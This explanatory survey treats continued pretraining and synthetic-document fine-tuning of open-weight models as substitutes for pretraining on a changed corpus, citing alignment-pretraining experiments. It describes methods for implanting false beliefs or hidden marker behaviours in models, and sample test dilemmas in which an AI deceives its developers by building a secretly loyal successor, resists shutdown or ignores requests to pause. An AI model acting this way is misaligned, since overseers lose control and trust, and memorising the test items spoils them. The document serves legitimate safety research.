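# Continued pretraining and synthetic-document fine-tuning of large open-weight models as substitutes for pretraining from scratch

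## Pretraining, later training and what a substitute must reproduce

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training. The developer runs a corpus of trillions of tokens from web pages, books, papers and code through the network, adjusting its parameters after every batch to improve its predictions of the next token. Later, shorter stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks.

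Several questions in AI safety are about how a model's pretraining corpus affects its behavior, such as whether an assistant would deceive people less often if it had never been trained on fiction about deceitful machines, or behave better if it had been trained on a great deal of text about well-behaved ones. The direct test is to pretrain a second model from scratch on a changed corpus and compare the two. At the size of the models people now use, almost no university or independent group can afford this. The substitute is to take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further on the text in question.

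Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, too few for tool use or long agentic tasks, so the researchers measured the models' choices in short written dilemmas. Studying sabotage over a day's work requires a far larger model, which such a group cannot pretrain. Companies with the money for pretraining can also use the substitute, since they cannot pretrain a new model for every draft of a set of documents.

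Further training clearly changes a model, but it is much harder to tell whether it changes the model in the way a different pretraining corpus would have. A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about pretraining has to address this question, while a developer who only wants a better-behaved assistant can ignore it, because the behaviour is the goal however it came about.

### The stages of training

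NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives token counts for most stages of an open model's training. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks, so only 12.7 billion of its 120.6 billion parameters are active for any one token.

NVIDIA pretrained the model on 25 trillion tokens. It chose the first 20 trillion for breadth, then shifted the mixture towards higher-quality sources such as Wikipedia for the last 5 trillion. During this second phase it also annealed the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, lowering it from 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. NVIDIA then trained the model on 34 billion tokens in sequences about a million tokens long, and on 17 billion more that alternated long sequences with short ones. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

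NVIDIA turned the base model into an assistant through post-training. It began with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate more than 7 million example conversations and task transcripts. It then ran three stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One stage used tasks with checkable answers, one used software engineering tasks, and one used scores from a second model trained on human preferences.

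Developers do not agree on where pretraining stops. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "midtraining" has no standard definition. It usually means a shorter stage of next-token training on a selected mixture of text, between pretraining and post-training. NVIDIA counts its last 5 trillion tokens as pretraining, where others would call them midtraining. The Allen Institute for AI, which does use the term, pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) on 5.5 trillion tokens. It then midtrained the model on 100 billion tokens, in two parallel runs whose weights it merged, and trained it on long documents for another 100 billion. Continued pretraining means further next-token training of a finished checkpoint, though Liu and colleagues use the term only when no general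 text remains in the mixture.

Base models have usually been trained on some assistant-style text. NVIDIA's pretraining mixture contains synthetic data in the style of fine-tuning examples, and the Olmo 3 midtraining mixture includes instructions and worked reasoning. So a researcher who starts from a base model avoids the effects of post-training, but the model has still learned something about what an AI assistant sounds like.

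### Where a researcher with released weights can step in

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) describe the main options in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. The one they call faithful is to train the base model on the new documents and then repeat post-training. Each revision of the documents requires another round of post-training, which is a large undertaking for a modern model. The common shortcut is to train the finished assistant on the documents directly. This avoids repeating post-training, but the model sees the documents after it has developed its habits as an assistant, whereas it would have seen them before if they had been in the pretraining corpus.

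Their own proposal, grafting, tries to keep the order without paying for it. The researcher trains on the base model, records the resulting change in the weights, Δ, and adds it to the finished assistant. In symbols,

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base),

where θ_base and θ_post are the weights before and after post-training. Read from the right-hand side, this is the base model plus the new documents plus the post-training that the developer already did. The identity is exact as arithmetic. What it leaves open is whether post-training would have moved the altered base model by the same amount in the same direction, and grafting has to assume that it roughly would.

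Both grafting and the faithful way need the base model, which many developers publish. NVIDIA has released base models for Nemotron 3 Super, for the 550-billion-parameter model of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and for the newer generation in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). However, Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no released base version. Unusually, Olmo 3's developers also published the intermediate checkpoints and the data, so a researcher can branch off partway through pretraining, though at no more than 32 billion parameters.

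Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 that were open-weight but not fully open, 23 gave the size of the corpus to the required standard. None of the 27 met the criteria for the mix of domains, replicable data or access to training code. Someone who downloads such a model typically knows how much text it was trained on but has only a loose idea of what that text was. Distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of a larger one, makes the sources even harder to identify. The Nemotron 3.5 models went through a trillion tokens of distillation, so their teachers' training data also influenced them indirectly.

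### The counterfactual and the meaning of fidelity

Pretraining on the original corpus, D, produced the model M. Pretraining on a changed corpus, D′, would have produced a different model, M′. The substitute is to train M further, producing a third model, M*, in the hope that M* can stand in for M′.

Later training could substitute for pretraining from scratch if the order of training made no difference. For some simple statistical models, the training objective has a single best solution, and training to completion finds it whatever order the examples come in. This isn't guaranteed for language models. They see most text about once, at a learning rate that changes during training, and many different settings of the weights predict text about equally well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes training as apparently path-dependent, meaning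 that what a model sees early can have lasting effects on its behaviour. How much this matters for any given change has to be tested by experiment.

Fidelity is how closely the effect of late training, M* minus M, matches the effect of the changed corpus, M′ minus M. The subtraction refers to measured behaviour and not to weights. Let B be some measurement, such as the share of test cases in which an assistant admits a mistake, and let post(·) stand for a fixed post-training recipe. Then

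- the effect of late training is B(post(M*)) − B(post(M));
- the effect of the corpus is B(post(M′)) − B(post(M)).

The smaller the gap between these two numbers, the higher the fidelity. M cancels out of the gap, which equals B(post(M*)) − B(post(M′)), but judging its size still requires M. A gap of five points is minor if the changed corpus moved behaviour by forty points, but rules out the substitute if it moved behaviour by only four. Two runs on an identical corpus also produce slightly different models, so a gap no larger than that variation is little evidence of low fidelity.

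In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the influence of training data is defined only once three things are fixed: the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the data, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. Changing any of them can change the correct answer, even if every quantity is computed exactly. Late training changes the training process, because it continues from M instead of starting again on D′. Measuring M* more precisely therefore does not reduce the gap between M* and M′.

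The models are compared after post-training because people use models in that form, and because post-training can erase, weaken or amplify the effects of earlier training. All three models must also get the same post-training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies this logic to a single stage by removing it and running the next stage from the last earlier checkpoint, with the next stage's data and settings unchanged. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) similarly applies identical fine-tuning to the untouched base model and every midtrained checkpoint. With reinforcement learning, the same recipe can produce different training text for each model, because each model learns from attempts it generates itself. NVIDIA also dropped the prompts that its fine-tuned model already answered reliably, so its recipe might select different prompts when run on M′.

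Nobody can afford to train M′ at large scale, so direct measurements of fidelity come from small models, and the evidence for large models has to be indirect.

### Five tests

No single number settles whether M* resembles M′. Five separate comparisons are useful, and a substitute may pass some and fail others.

1. Sign and size of the behavioural effect. M* should differ from M in the same direction as M′ does, and by about as much.
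2. Spread to new situations. If the change in M′ would carry over to settings that the added text never mentions, the change in M* should carry over to them too, and should stop where that of M′ stops.
3. Survival of later training. After the same further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as much of the effect should remain in M* as in M′.
4. Internal representation. Researchers can read some of what a model encodes from its internal activations. A belief that M′ would hold as ordinary knowledge should not sit in M* as a recognisable patch.
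5. Side effects on capability. M* should not lose skills, general knowledge or coherence that M′ would have kept.

Nutter and colleagues grade trained models on expression of the intended behaviour, capability, and coherence. A model is coherent in their sense if its unrelated beliefs and preferences stay intact. Expression corresponds to the size of the effect, and the other two correspond to side effects. Fidelity also depends on how M* compares with M′. If the changed corpus would have made the model worse at arithmetic, a faithful M* is also worse at arithmetic.

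Late training does carry a risk of its own here, and a bound from Liu and colleagues makes it easy to see. Write J_old for the model's average error on its original text and J_new for its error on the new text. One step of plain gradient descent on the new text, with learning rate η, changes J_old by at most

−η ⟨∇J_old, ∇J_new⟩ + (L/2) η² ‖∇J_new‖²,

where L limits how sharply J_old can curve. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative and learning the new text helps with the old. If they conflict, the first term is positive and the model can forget. Liu and colleagues derive this for post-training, but the inequality holds for any later stage. It also explains why researchers mix in replay data, ordinary text of the kind the model has already seen: part of each step then reduces J_old directly. In pretraining on D′ the new text arrives among everything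 else, and trillions of further tokens can repair whatever it disturbs.

An invented example shows how a substitute can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose D′ is D plus a million stories in which AI systems stop work when someone asks them to, scattered throughout pretraining. M* gets the same stories at the end. After identical post-training, an operator tells each assistant to stop in the middle of a task. M complies 60% of the time, while M′ and M* both comply 90% of the time. M* therefore matches M′ exactly on the sign and size of the effect.

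Now the request to pause comes in a colleague's note, left in a cell of the spreadsheet the assistant is editing. M′ complies 85% of the time, M* 62% and M 60%. This could happen because M′ was trained on the stories while it was still learning what AI systems do, and then built on what it had learned as it was trained to predict forum posts, novels and code comments. M* had already learned what AI systems do before it was trained on the stories, so the easiest way to predict them may have been a narrow rule about texts that look like those stories. M* could also err in the other direction, complying more often than M′ at first because the stories came last in its training, and then losing the effect sooner under further training.

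### Adding, reweighting and removing text

D′ can differ from D by adding a kind of text that D lacks, reweighting the kinds of text in D (changing their shares of the corpus), or removing a kind entirely. Late training is not equally suited to these three changes. Minder and colleagues also list rewriting and tagging among the ways people alter a corpus. Rewriting a document amounts to removing one document and adding another.

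In practice the categories overlap. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, then resampled from the remaining data to keep the corpus the same size, which slightly increased the weight of everything else. Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents in their filtered model's training batches but gave the model no training signal for predicting them. Both methods can reasonably be called "removing" data, but each defines a slightly different M′.

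Adding documents is the easiest change to imitate in late training, since the same documents can go in at the end. The researcher still has to choose the amount carefully. Text that makes up 1% of a 25-trillion-token corpus comes to 250 billion tokens, about five times as many as in Nemotron 3 Super's long-context stage. A researcher who uses one billion tokens instead has changed both the timing and the amount, and cannot tell from the result which mattered. Upweighting can be imitated in much the same way, by training the model on more text of a kind it has already been trained on, provided the researcher can find such text.

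Downweighting or removing text is harder to reproduce, because M has already learned from it. *GUDA* (2026) frames removal, for image generators, as the question of how the model would behave if a group of data had been absent from training. Retraining without the group answers this directly. Unlearning, which is further training meant to cancel the group's influence, gives an approximation. With language models, it is also hard to be sure of finding all the relevant text when the developer never described the corpus. Training M to stop producing something may also leave intact what the text taught it, in which case M* would look like M′ until someone trained it a little further.

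## How synthetic documents are written and trained into a released model

The text a researcher wants to add to a corpus often barely exists. For example, nobody has written a million stories about AI systems that stop work when asked. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), one language model writes the documents and the researcher trains another model on them as though they were ordinary pretraining text. Most later work adapts the pipeline from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025).

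### From a described world to a corpus

The pipeline starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which a chosen claim is true. One test claim is that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual advice is 350°F. The description has to be long because the claim alone doesn't specify its consequences. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) gives the example of gravity following an inverse cube law, which leaves open whether the Earth's year would have a different length or something would keep it the same. Without a shared description, different documents would give different answers.

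Wang and colleagues derive a list of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbook chapters. The model expands each type into specific ideas, writes several documents for each idea, and then criticises and rewrites every document.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas. The researchers generated a random number of documents for each idea, from 1 to 10, so the total would be around 180,000 if the draws averaged 5.5. The same method can instil a behaviour as well as a belief. The researchers wanted the trained model to put a particular marker in its outputs, so they wrote a universe context whose facts would lead it to do so.

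Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened the implanted belief. They later found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of rewriting helped, but a second added no benefit. They then had Anthropic's model Claude improve different features of a set of poor documents. Making the documents agree with the universe context, or state its content more directly, helped a great deal. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference.

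Synthetic documents that all make the same point plainly are useful for implanting a fact, but less suitable for imitating a corpus, because real text on most subjects is vague and often contradicts itself. Training on tens of thousands of such documents gives a model a clearer signal than most changed pretraining corpora would have.

Researchers also filter the generator's output. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, discard incoherent or off-topic documents. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, advises generating about five documents first, reading them, and correcting the description before generating more. The documents can still be repetitive. Apollo once found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic data. It now gives the generator a list of names and phrases to avoid, and has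 also had success putting randomly generated names in the prompt.

### Why varied documents teach more than repetition

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) aimed to teach a model true material from a small library, but their results help explain why tens of thousands of documents about one fact are useful. The library held 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on multiple-choice questions about these texts, without access to them. Before any further training, the model answered 39.5% correctly. After four passes through the library itself, with some general web text mixed in, it answered 38.2% correctly.

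Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps. A language model first lists the important entities in a text, such as people, places, objects and ideas. It then writes about how pairs and triples of these entities relate in the context of that text. For an article on American dentistry, it might write about fluoride and enamel, then about dentists and check-ups. Repeating this for many combinations turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training on these raised accuracy to 56.2%, and accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. The researchers also generated up to 38 million tokens of simple paraphrases of the library, but training on these improved accuracy much more slowly.

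EntiGraph adds connections that paraphrases lack. If one passage relates A to B and another relates B to C, a model trained on both may never learn how A relates to C. Paraphrasing either passage doesn't help, but a new document about A and C can state the relation directly. Different wording does not explain the gap between the two methods. About 21% of the two-token sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the source texts, compared with 23% for EntiGraph, so by this measure the paraphrases differed from the source at least as much.

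Yang and colleagues turn this into a small mathematical model. There are V entities, and the source states the relation between any ordered pair with probability p = λ/V, so each entity has about λ stated relations. The learner memorises exactly the relations in its training text. Each round of synthesis picks a pair at random and looks for a chain of stated relations linking the first entity to the second. If there is one, the new text relates the first entity to everything along the chain. After t rounds, the share of relations that the learner knows is approximately

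Acc(t) ≈ p + C (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

where μ(k) is the share of linked pairs of kind k and aₖ is the chance that one round covers such a pair. Accuracy rises linearly at first, then logarithmically, and finally levels off. The ceiling depends on C, the share of pairs that any chain connects. For a large set of entities C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)). With λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20 and C about 0.63. So a source that directly states two relations per entity, a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, implies nearly two thirds of them.

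Yang and colleagues also generated documents with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to test whether the trained model was picking up knowledge from GPT-4, which wrote the original documents. Accuracy was lower throughout but rose at the same rate with more text, which suggests that most of the gain came from the library.

Experiments on false facts support the same conclusion. Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related reasoning. Plain expository text also did worse than documents with the same number of tokens. In *A Fictional Q&A Dataset* (2025), structured lists of facts improved question-answering the least of all the formats.

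Repetition can still be useful once the documents vary enough. Apollo kept the total at about 20.5 million tokens and compared one, three, five and seven passes over correspondingly smaller sets. Three passes worked best in several experiments. Slocum and colleagues could also use substantially fewer distinct documents for plausible facts. But for one highly implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of training steps.

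Varied synthetic documents make it harder to test whether late training spreads to new situations as pretraining on a changed corpus would. A generator that covers a fact from every angle writes out many of its implications. M*, the late-trained model, may then apply the fact in a seemingly new setting because a document described that setting, whereas M′, the model pretrained on the changed corpus, might have had to infer how the fact applies. A fair test needs situations that appear in neither the synthetic documents nor the changed corpus.

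### Making a fact easy to elicit, or making it ordinary

Training on the documents uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total. They usually used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model. Belief in the false fact typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Training on these documents alone also made the model bring up the subject unprompted. One model had learned a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, it gave Relyvrio as an example.

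Slocum and colleagues reduced unprompted mentions of the implanted fact in two ways. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages from C4, a public dataset, and they put a short fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document. The model reads the tag but isn't trained to predict it, so it learns to expect documents about the fact after the tag and ordinary text when the tag is absent. It can still use the fact when a question calls for it, but its tendency to mention the fact unprompted stays largely tied to the tag. Without the web pages, unprompted mentions increased, and when the researchers also trained the model to predict the tag, the belief became weaker.

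Apollo follows much of this recipe but has dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text too. Its standard run in 2026 uses about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens, or 20.5 million tokens in total. It trains with rank-32 LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The models are mostly gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open-weight assistants from OpenAI. Apollo's problem was the opposite of the one that worried Slocum and colleagues. Its models answered direct questions about the implanted fact correctly, but carried out evaluation tasks as if they had never been trained on it. Removing the tag and the web text made the models recall the fact more readily.

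A document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect a model that is rewriting TypeScript code, so Apollo suggests documents that discuss error handling in TypeScript rewrites. In some experiments, Apollo also pasted the evaluation prompts themselves in front of the training documents. This improved recall more than any other change, but it made some models write like web pages instead of assistants, and Apollo has largely stopped doing it.

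Each of these changes makes the model more likely to act on the fact but also makes the training less like pretraining. In a corpus of 25 trillion tokens, 20 million tokens are less than one part in a million. Synthetic documents make up half of the training data in Slocum and colleagues' mixture and all of it in Apollo's runs without web text. M′ might have learned the fact but rarely use it when writing code. If so, a recipe tuned until the fact shows up in coding tasks will produce an effect that the changed corpus would not have had.

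This is a reasonable trade-off for Apollo, which wants to see what a model does when it acts on a given belief. But a study of pretraining is partly trying to measure how readily the model recalls the fact, and tuning that by hand fixes the result in advance. Using the tag and the web text does not fully solve the problem, because real web pages carry no such tag, and a null result may only mean that 20 million tokens were too few. A researcher can run both recipes and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the result depends on the recipe and is not yet much evidence about the corpus.

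### Replay and the learning rate

The web pages in Slocum and colleagues' mixture also serve as replay data. Yang and colleagues used less replay data, drawing each training batch with 10% probability from RedPajama, a public imitation of a pretraining corpus. True replay would use the model's own pretraining data, which most developers of open-weight models do not release. C4 or RedPajama is a reasonable guess at that data because developers widely use web crawls, but training on either can also shift the model towards whatever that collection contains.

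Sutradhar and Roger replace the missing data with ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers. They train one model on these together with documents about thousands of different false facts, putting the relevant fact in the prompt for each document. Slocum and colleagues also tried penalising the trained model for departing from the original's predictions on ordinary text. This reduced unprompted mentions only when the penalty was very large, and even then the tag worked better.

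The learning rate is a further difficulty. By the end of pretraining, annealing has brought it close to its minimum, so new text changes the weights only slowly. The usual remedy is re-warming, which means raising the rate again and then letting it decay. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), this appeared necessary for learning a new corpus well. But in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), re-warming raised a model's loss on the Pile by as much as 0.1 even when training continued on the Pile itself, the corpus used for pretraining. When the same schedule was used with a different corpus, loss on the Pile rose by 0.35. Some of the forgetting that people attribute to new text therefore comes from the schedule.

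*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) continued training a model from 8 trillion to 8.3 trillion tokens and found that any learning-rate warm-up lowered its benchmark scores. It recommends decaying the rate directly from its final pretraining value. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it might seem to, because the earlier work measured how well a model learned a new corpus, while *Reuse, Don't Retrain* added relatively little training to a model that had already seen far more text. The length of the re-warming seems to barely change the final loss, according to both earlier experiments and the calculations in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024).

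In practice, SDF runs are short and use low learning rates. Yang and colleagues trained all the weights at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Apollo's LoRA runs peak at 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ after 300 warm-up steps, which cover about a quarter of a single pass over its documents at a batch size of 8. Whatever the schedule, the right baseline for M* is a copy of M trained for the same number of steps, at the same rates, on replay data alone. Comparing M* with the untouched M would wrongly attribute changes caused by re-warming and replay to the documents.

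### Full-weight training and LoRA

Pretraining can move every weight freely. LoRA restricts the movement. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices A and B and uses

W + (α/r) BA

in place of W, where r is the rank and α a fixed scaling constant. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 it has 67 million entries, while a rank-64 adapter for it has about one million. Training then needs much less memory, and at the end the researcher can merge the product into W and use the model as normal. The change to each matrix, though, can never have a rank above r.

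A low-rank adapter seems to be enough to implant a single fact. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. When they cut the rank to 1, one pass over 40,000 documents implanted the belief much less effectively, but ten passes recovered most of the loss, so a very small change to the weights can hold a belief if training continues for long enough. They did not compare adapters with full-weight training. A broad change in how a model represents AI systems may also need a higher rank than a single fact does, because a changed corpus might have spread that change over many directions in the weights. A researcher imitating such a corpus therefore has more reason to train all the weights, as Yang and colleagues did, or at least to check that the result stops changing as the rank increases.

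### Where to start

Researchers can start from a checkpoint taken before annealing, a finished base model, or an assistant. Starting from an assistant is by far the easiest, and it is the only option for gpt-oss because OpenAI released no base models for it. But the documents then come after post-training, which can no longer weaken or reshape what they teach. They act directly on a finished character, so their effect could easily be larger than in M′. Training on plain documents can also damage the assistant's habits, including its ability to end a reply cleanly.

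Starting from a finished base model puts the synthetic documents at roughly the right point in training, after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use this placement for documents about the principles they want an assistant to follow. The approach requires another round of post-training and, usually, re-warming the learning rate. The documents also still come after any assistant-style text the base model was already trained on.

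Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* offers a rare chance to start from an earlier checkpoint of a large model. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active per token. Arcee saved it after 10 trillion tokens, before annealing and before any training on instruction data. The full run continued to 17 trillion tokens and produced an ordinary base model and a chat model, which Arcee also released. The company's announcement, *Trinity Large*, describes the early checkpoint as a way to study what a model learns "from the data alone".

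It suits this purpose mainly because the learning rate is still high, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the weights trained with the Adam optimiser and 8 × 10⁻⁴ for those trained with Muon. A researcher could make two branches, add the documents to one, and then anneal both on the same general text. Neither branch would need re-warming, and the model would train on the documents while it was still learning quickly. This is about as close as late training can get, at this size, to pretraining on a changed corpus, though the model has already trained on 10 trillion tokens without the documents.

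A researcher who starts from this checkpoint has to supply the text for annealing and everything needed to turn the result into an assistant. The checkpoint handles only 8,192 tokens at a time, so long agentic tasks would require long-context training as well. Arcee's finished models cannot serve as the control, because they differ from either branch by 7 trillion tokens of further training.

The checkpoint's training data also includes text by and about AI. Arcee's data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full 17-trillion-token mixture, largely by having models rephrase existing text. At least a trillion of these must fall within the first 10 trillion tokens, since the later phases total only 7 trillion. Leaving out instruction data also does not remove news stories about chatbots, science fiction, or conversations that people have posted online.

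Not having the original corpus makes results harder to interpret, whichever model a researcher starts from. If a researcher adds stories about cooperative AI systems and sees no change, the model might be insensitive to such stories, or its original corpus might have contained so many that more made no difference. The researcher can't count them without the corpus, but can measure the probability the model assigns to specific claims before further training. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model assigned to false answers predicted how well SDF would later implant them, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Taking the same measurement on two candidate starting models would at least show whether they initially assign similar probabilities to those answers.

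### Grafting

Grafting, proposed by Nutter and colleagues, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting weight change Δ to the finished assistant. With full-weight training, the researcher finds Δ by subtracting the original base weights from the new ones. With LoRA, the product (α/r)BA is already the difference for each matrix. The two models must have the same architecture, and the base should be the one from which the developer made the assistant. A researcher could in principle graft Δ from Trinity-Large-TrueBase onto Arcee's chat model, but the two are separated by 7 trillion tokens of pretraining as well as by post-training, so there is less reason to expect Δ to have the same effect in both.

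Grafting assumes that post-training would leave Δ, the change to the base model's weights, nearly intact. Let P(θ) be the weights that post-training produces from starting weights θ. Repeating post-training on the changed base model would give P(θ_base + Δ), which for a small Δ is close to P(θ_base) + JΔ, where the matrix J describes how small changes in the starting weights affect the final weights. Grafting gives P(θ_base) + Δ instead, so it is inaccurate when post-training would have erased, strengthened or redirected the change.

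Some studies examine redirection, in which documents change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues report that two models can go through identical alignment fine-tuning and end up with different values, depending on the documents each was trained on beforehand. A graft lacks this part of the effect because the assistant was fine-tuned without first being trained on the documents.

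## Documents about AI added early or late in the same small models

Tice and colleagues directly compared M′, pretrained on a changed corpus, with M*, which got the new documents about how AI systems behave late. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters. When the documents described well-behaved AI, the early model and one of the two late models made nearly the same choices after identical post-training. Early and late training on documents about misbehaving AI moved the finished assistant in opposite directions.

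### One set of documents, three points in training

Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of long web documents, higher-quality text, and multiple-choice questions. The questions made up one billion of those tokens and were meant to train the models on the test's format.

The test has 4,174 questions, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or make it appear faithful while being loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings and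 both orders of the options.

About two thirds of the questions (2,671) came from blog posts, essays and podcasts. For each of these, the researchers had other language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, and totaled about 11 billion tokens. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook. The researchers left these without documents to test whether any effect spread to them.

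They then trained models on one kind of document, aligned or misaligned, at one of three points:

- throughout, with 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1% of each stage;
- in midtraining only, with the same 500 million tokens, starting from the baseline's own pretraining checkpoint;
- in a final continuation of 1 billion tokens on the finished baseline, half of it those same 500 million tokens and half replay data from midtraining.

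Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The baseline is M, the model with documents throughout is M′, and the other two are versions of M*. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents. The post-trained scores come from prompts that only explain how to answer.

| Documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training | Difference from baseline after post-training |
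|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | |
| None, and text about AI filtered out | 0 | 30.9 | 30.8 | −4.1 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | −21.7 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | −10.7 |
| Aligned AI, final continuation | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | −19.7 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 | −8.0 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 | +9.7 |
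| Misaligned AI, final continuation | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 | +10.8 |

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In the base models, documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% when included throughout training. Adding them late cut the rate further, to 6% when they were added in midtraining and below 1% when they were added in the final continuation. From the base models alone, one would conclude that late training overshoots the effect of including the documents throughout.

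Post-training changed this. The model with documents throughout ended at 13.2%, the model with the final continuation at 15.2%, and the baseline at 34.9%, so the continuation reproduced about nine tenths of the effect of the changed corpus. Adding the same 500 million tokens during midtraining reproduced only half of it. The documents made up 1% of the midtraining mixture and half of the continuation, and the continuation came last, so either concentration or recency could account for the difference. Both recipes are reasonable ways to add documents late, but the choice between them considerably changes how well the substitute appears to work.

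The effect also spread to the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. On these, the post-trained baseline chose the misaligned action 29.2% of the time, the continuation 12.6%, and the model with documents throughout 9.6%. This isn't a very demanding test of spread, since the textbook questions have the same format as the questions with matching documents and cover much the same risks.

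The late models lost more of their advantage in post-training. The base models' questions began by telling the model that it was an AI, so the closest comparison is with the post-trained scores under the prompt "You are an AI assistant." From base model to assistant, the misalignment rate rose by 3 points with documents throughout, by 14 points with documents in midtraining, and by 13 or 14 points with the final continuation. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ordinary training data, using a fixed amount of specialised data split between pretraining and a dedicated later stage. Saving more of the data for the later stage gave a better initial fit, but mixing some of it into pretraining made the result more robust to further training.

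So the small difference between 13.2% and 15.2% may partly depend on when post-training stopped. When Tice and colleagues trained their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, however, the misalignment rates stayed about the same. They did not try reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the post-training of current models.

The side effects also differed, though it is hard to say how much of this is noise. Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks was 49% for the baseline, 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% for both late versions. The late models scored lower than the early one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (47% against 51%), but higher on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions (83% against 74%). The early model came from a fresh pretraining run with the data in a different order, while the late models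 inherited the baseline's pretraining, so some of these differences could come from the new run rather than the documents.

### Eleven times as much text

The model given documents throughout training saw 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, while the models given them late saw 0.5 billion. Timing and amount changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

This hardly matters to a developer, who can use the finding that half a billion tokens at the end of training did nearly as much good as 5.5 billion spread throughout. It matters more to a researcher who wants M* to stand in for M′, because the match could come from two errors that cancel: late documents may have a stronger effect per token, and the late models had fewer of them. If so, putting all 5.5 billion tokens into a late continuation would have too strong an effect, and there is no known rule for how much to cut the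 amount. Using one eleventh of the tokens was about right for the continuation but too little for midtraining.

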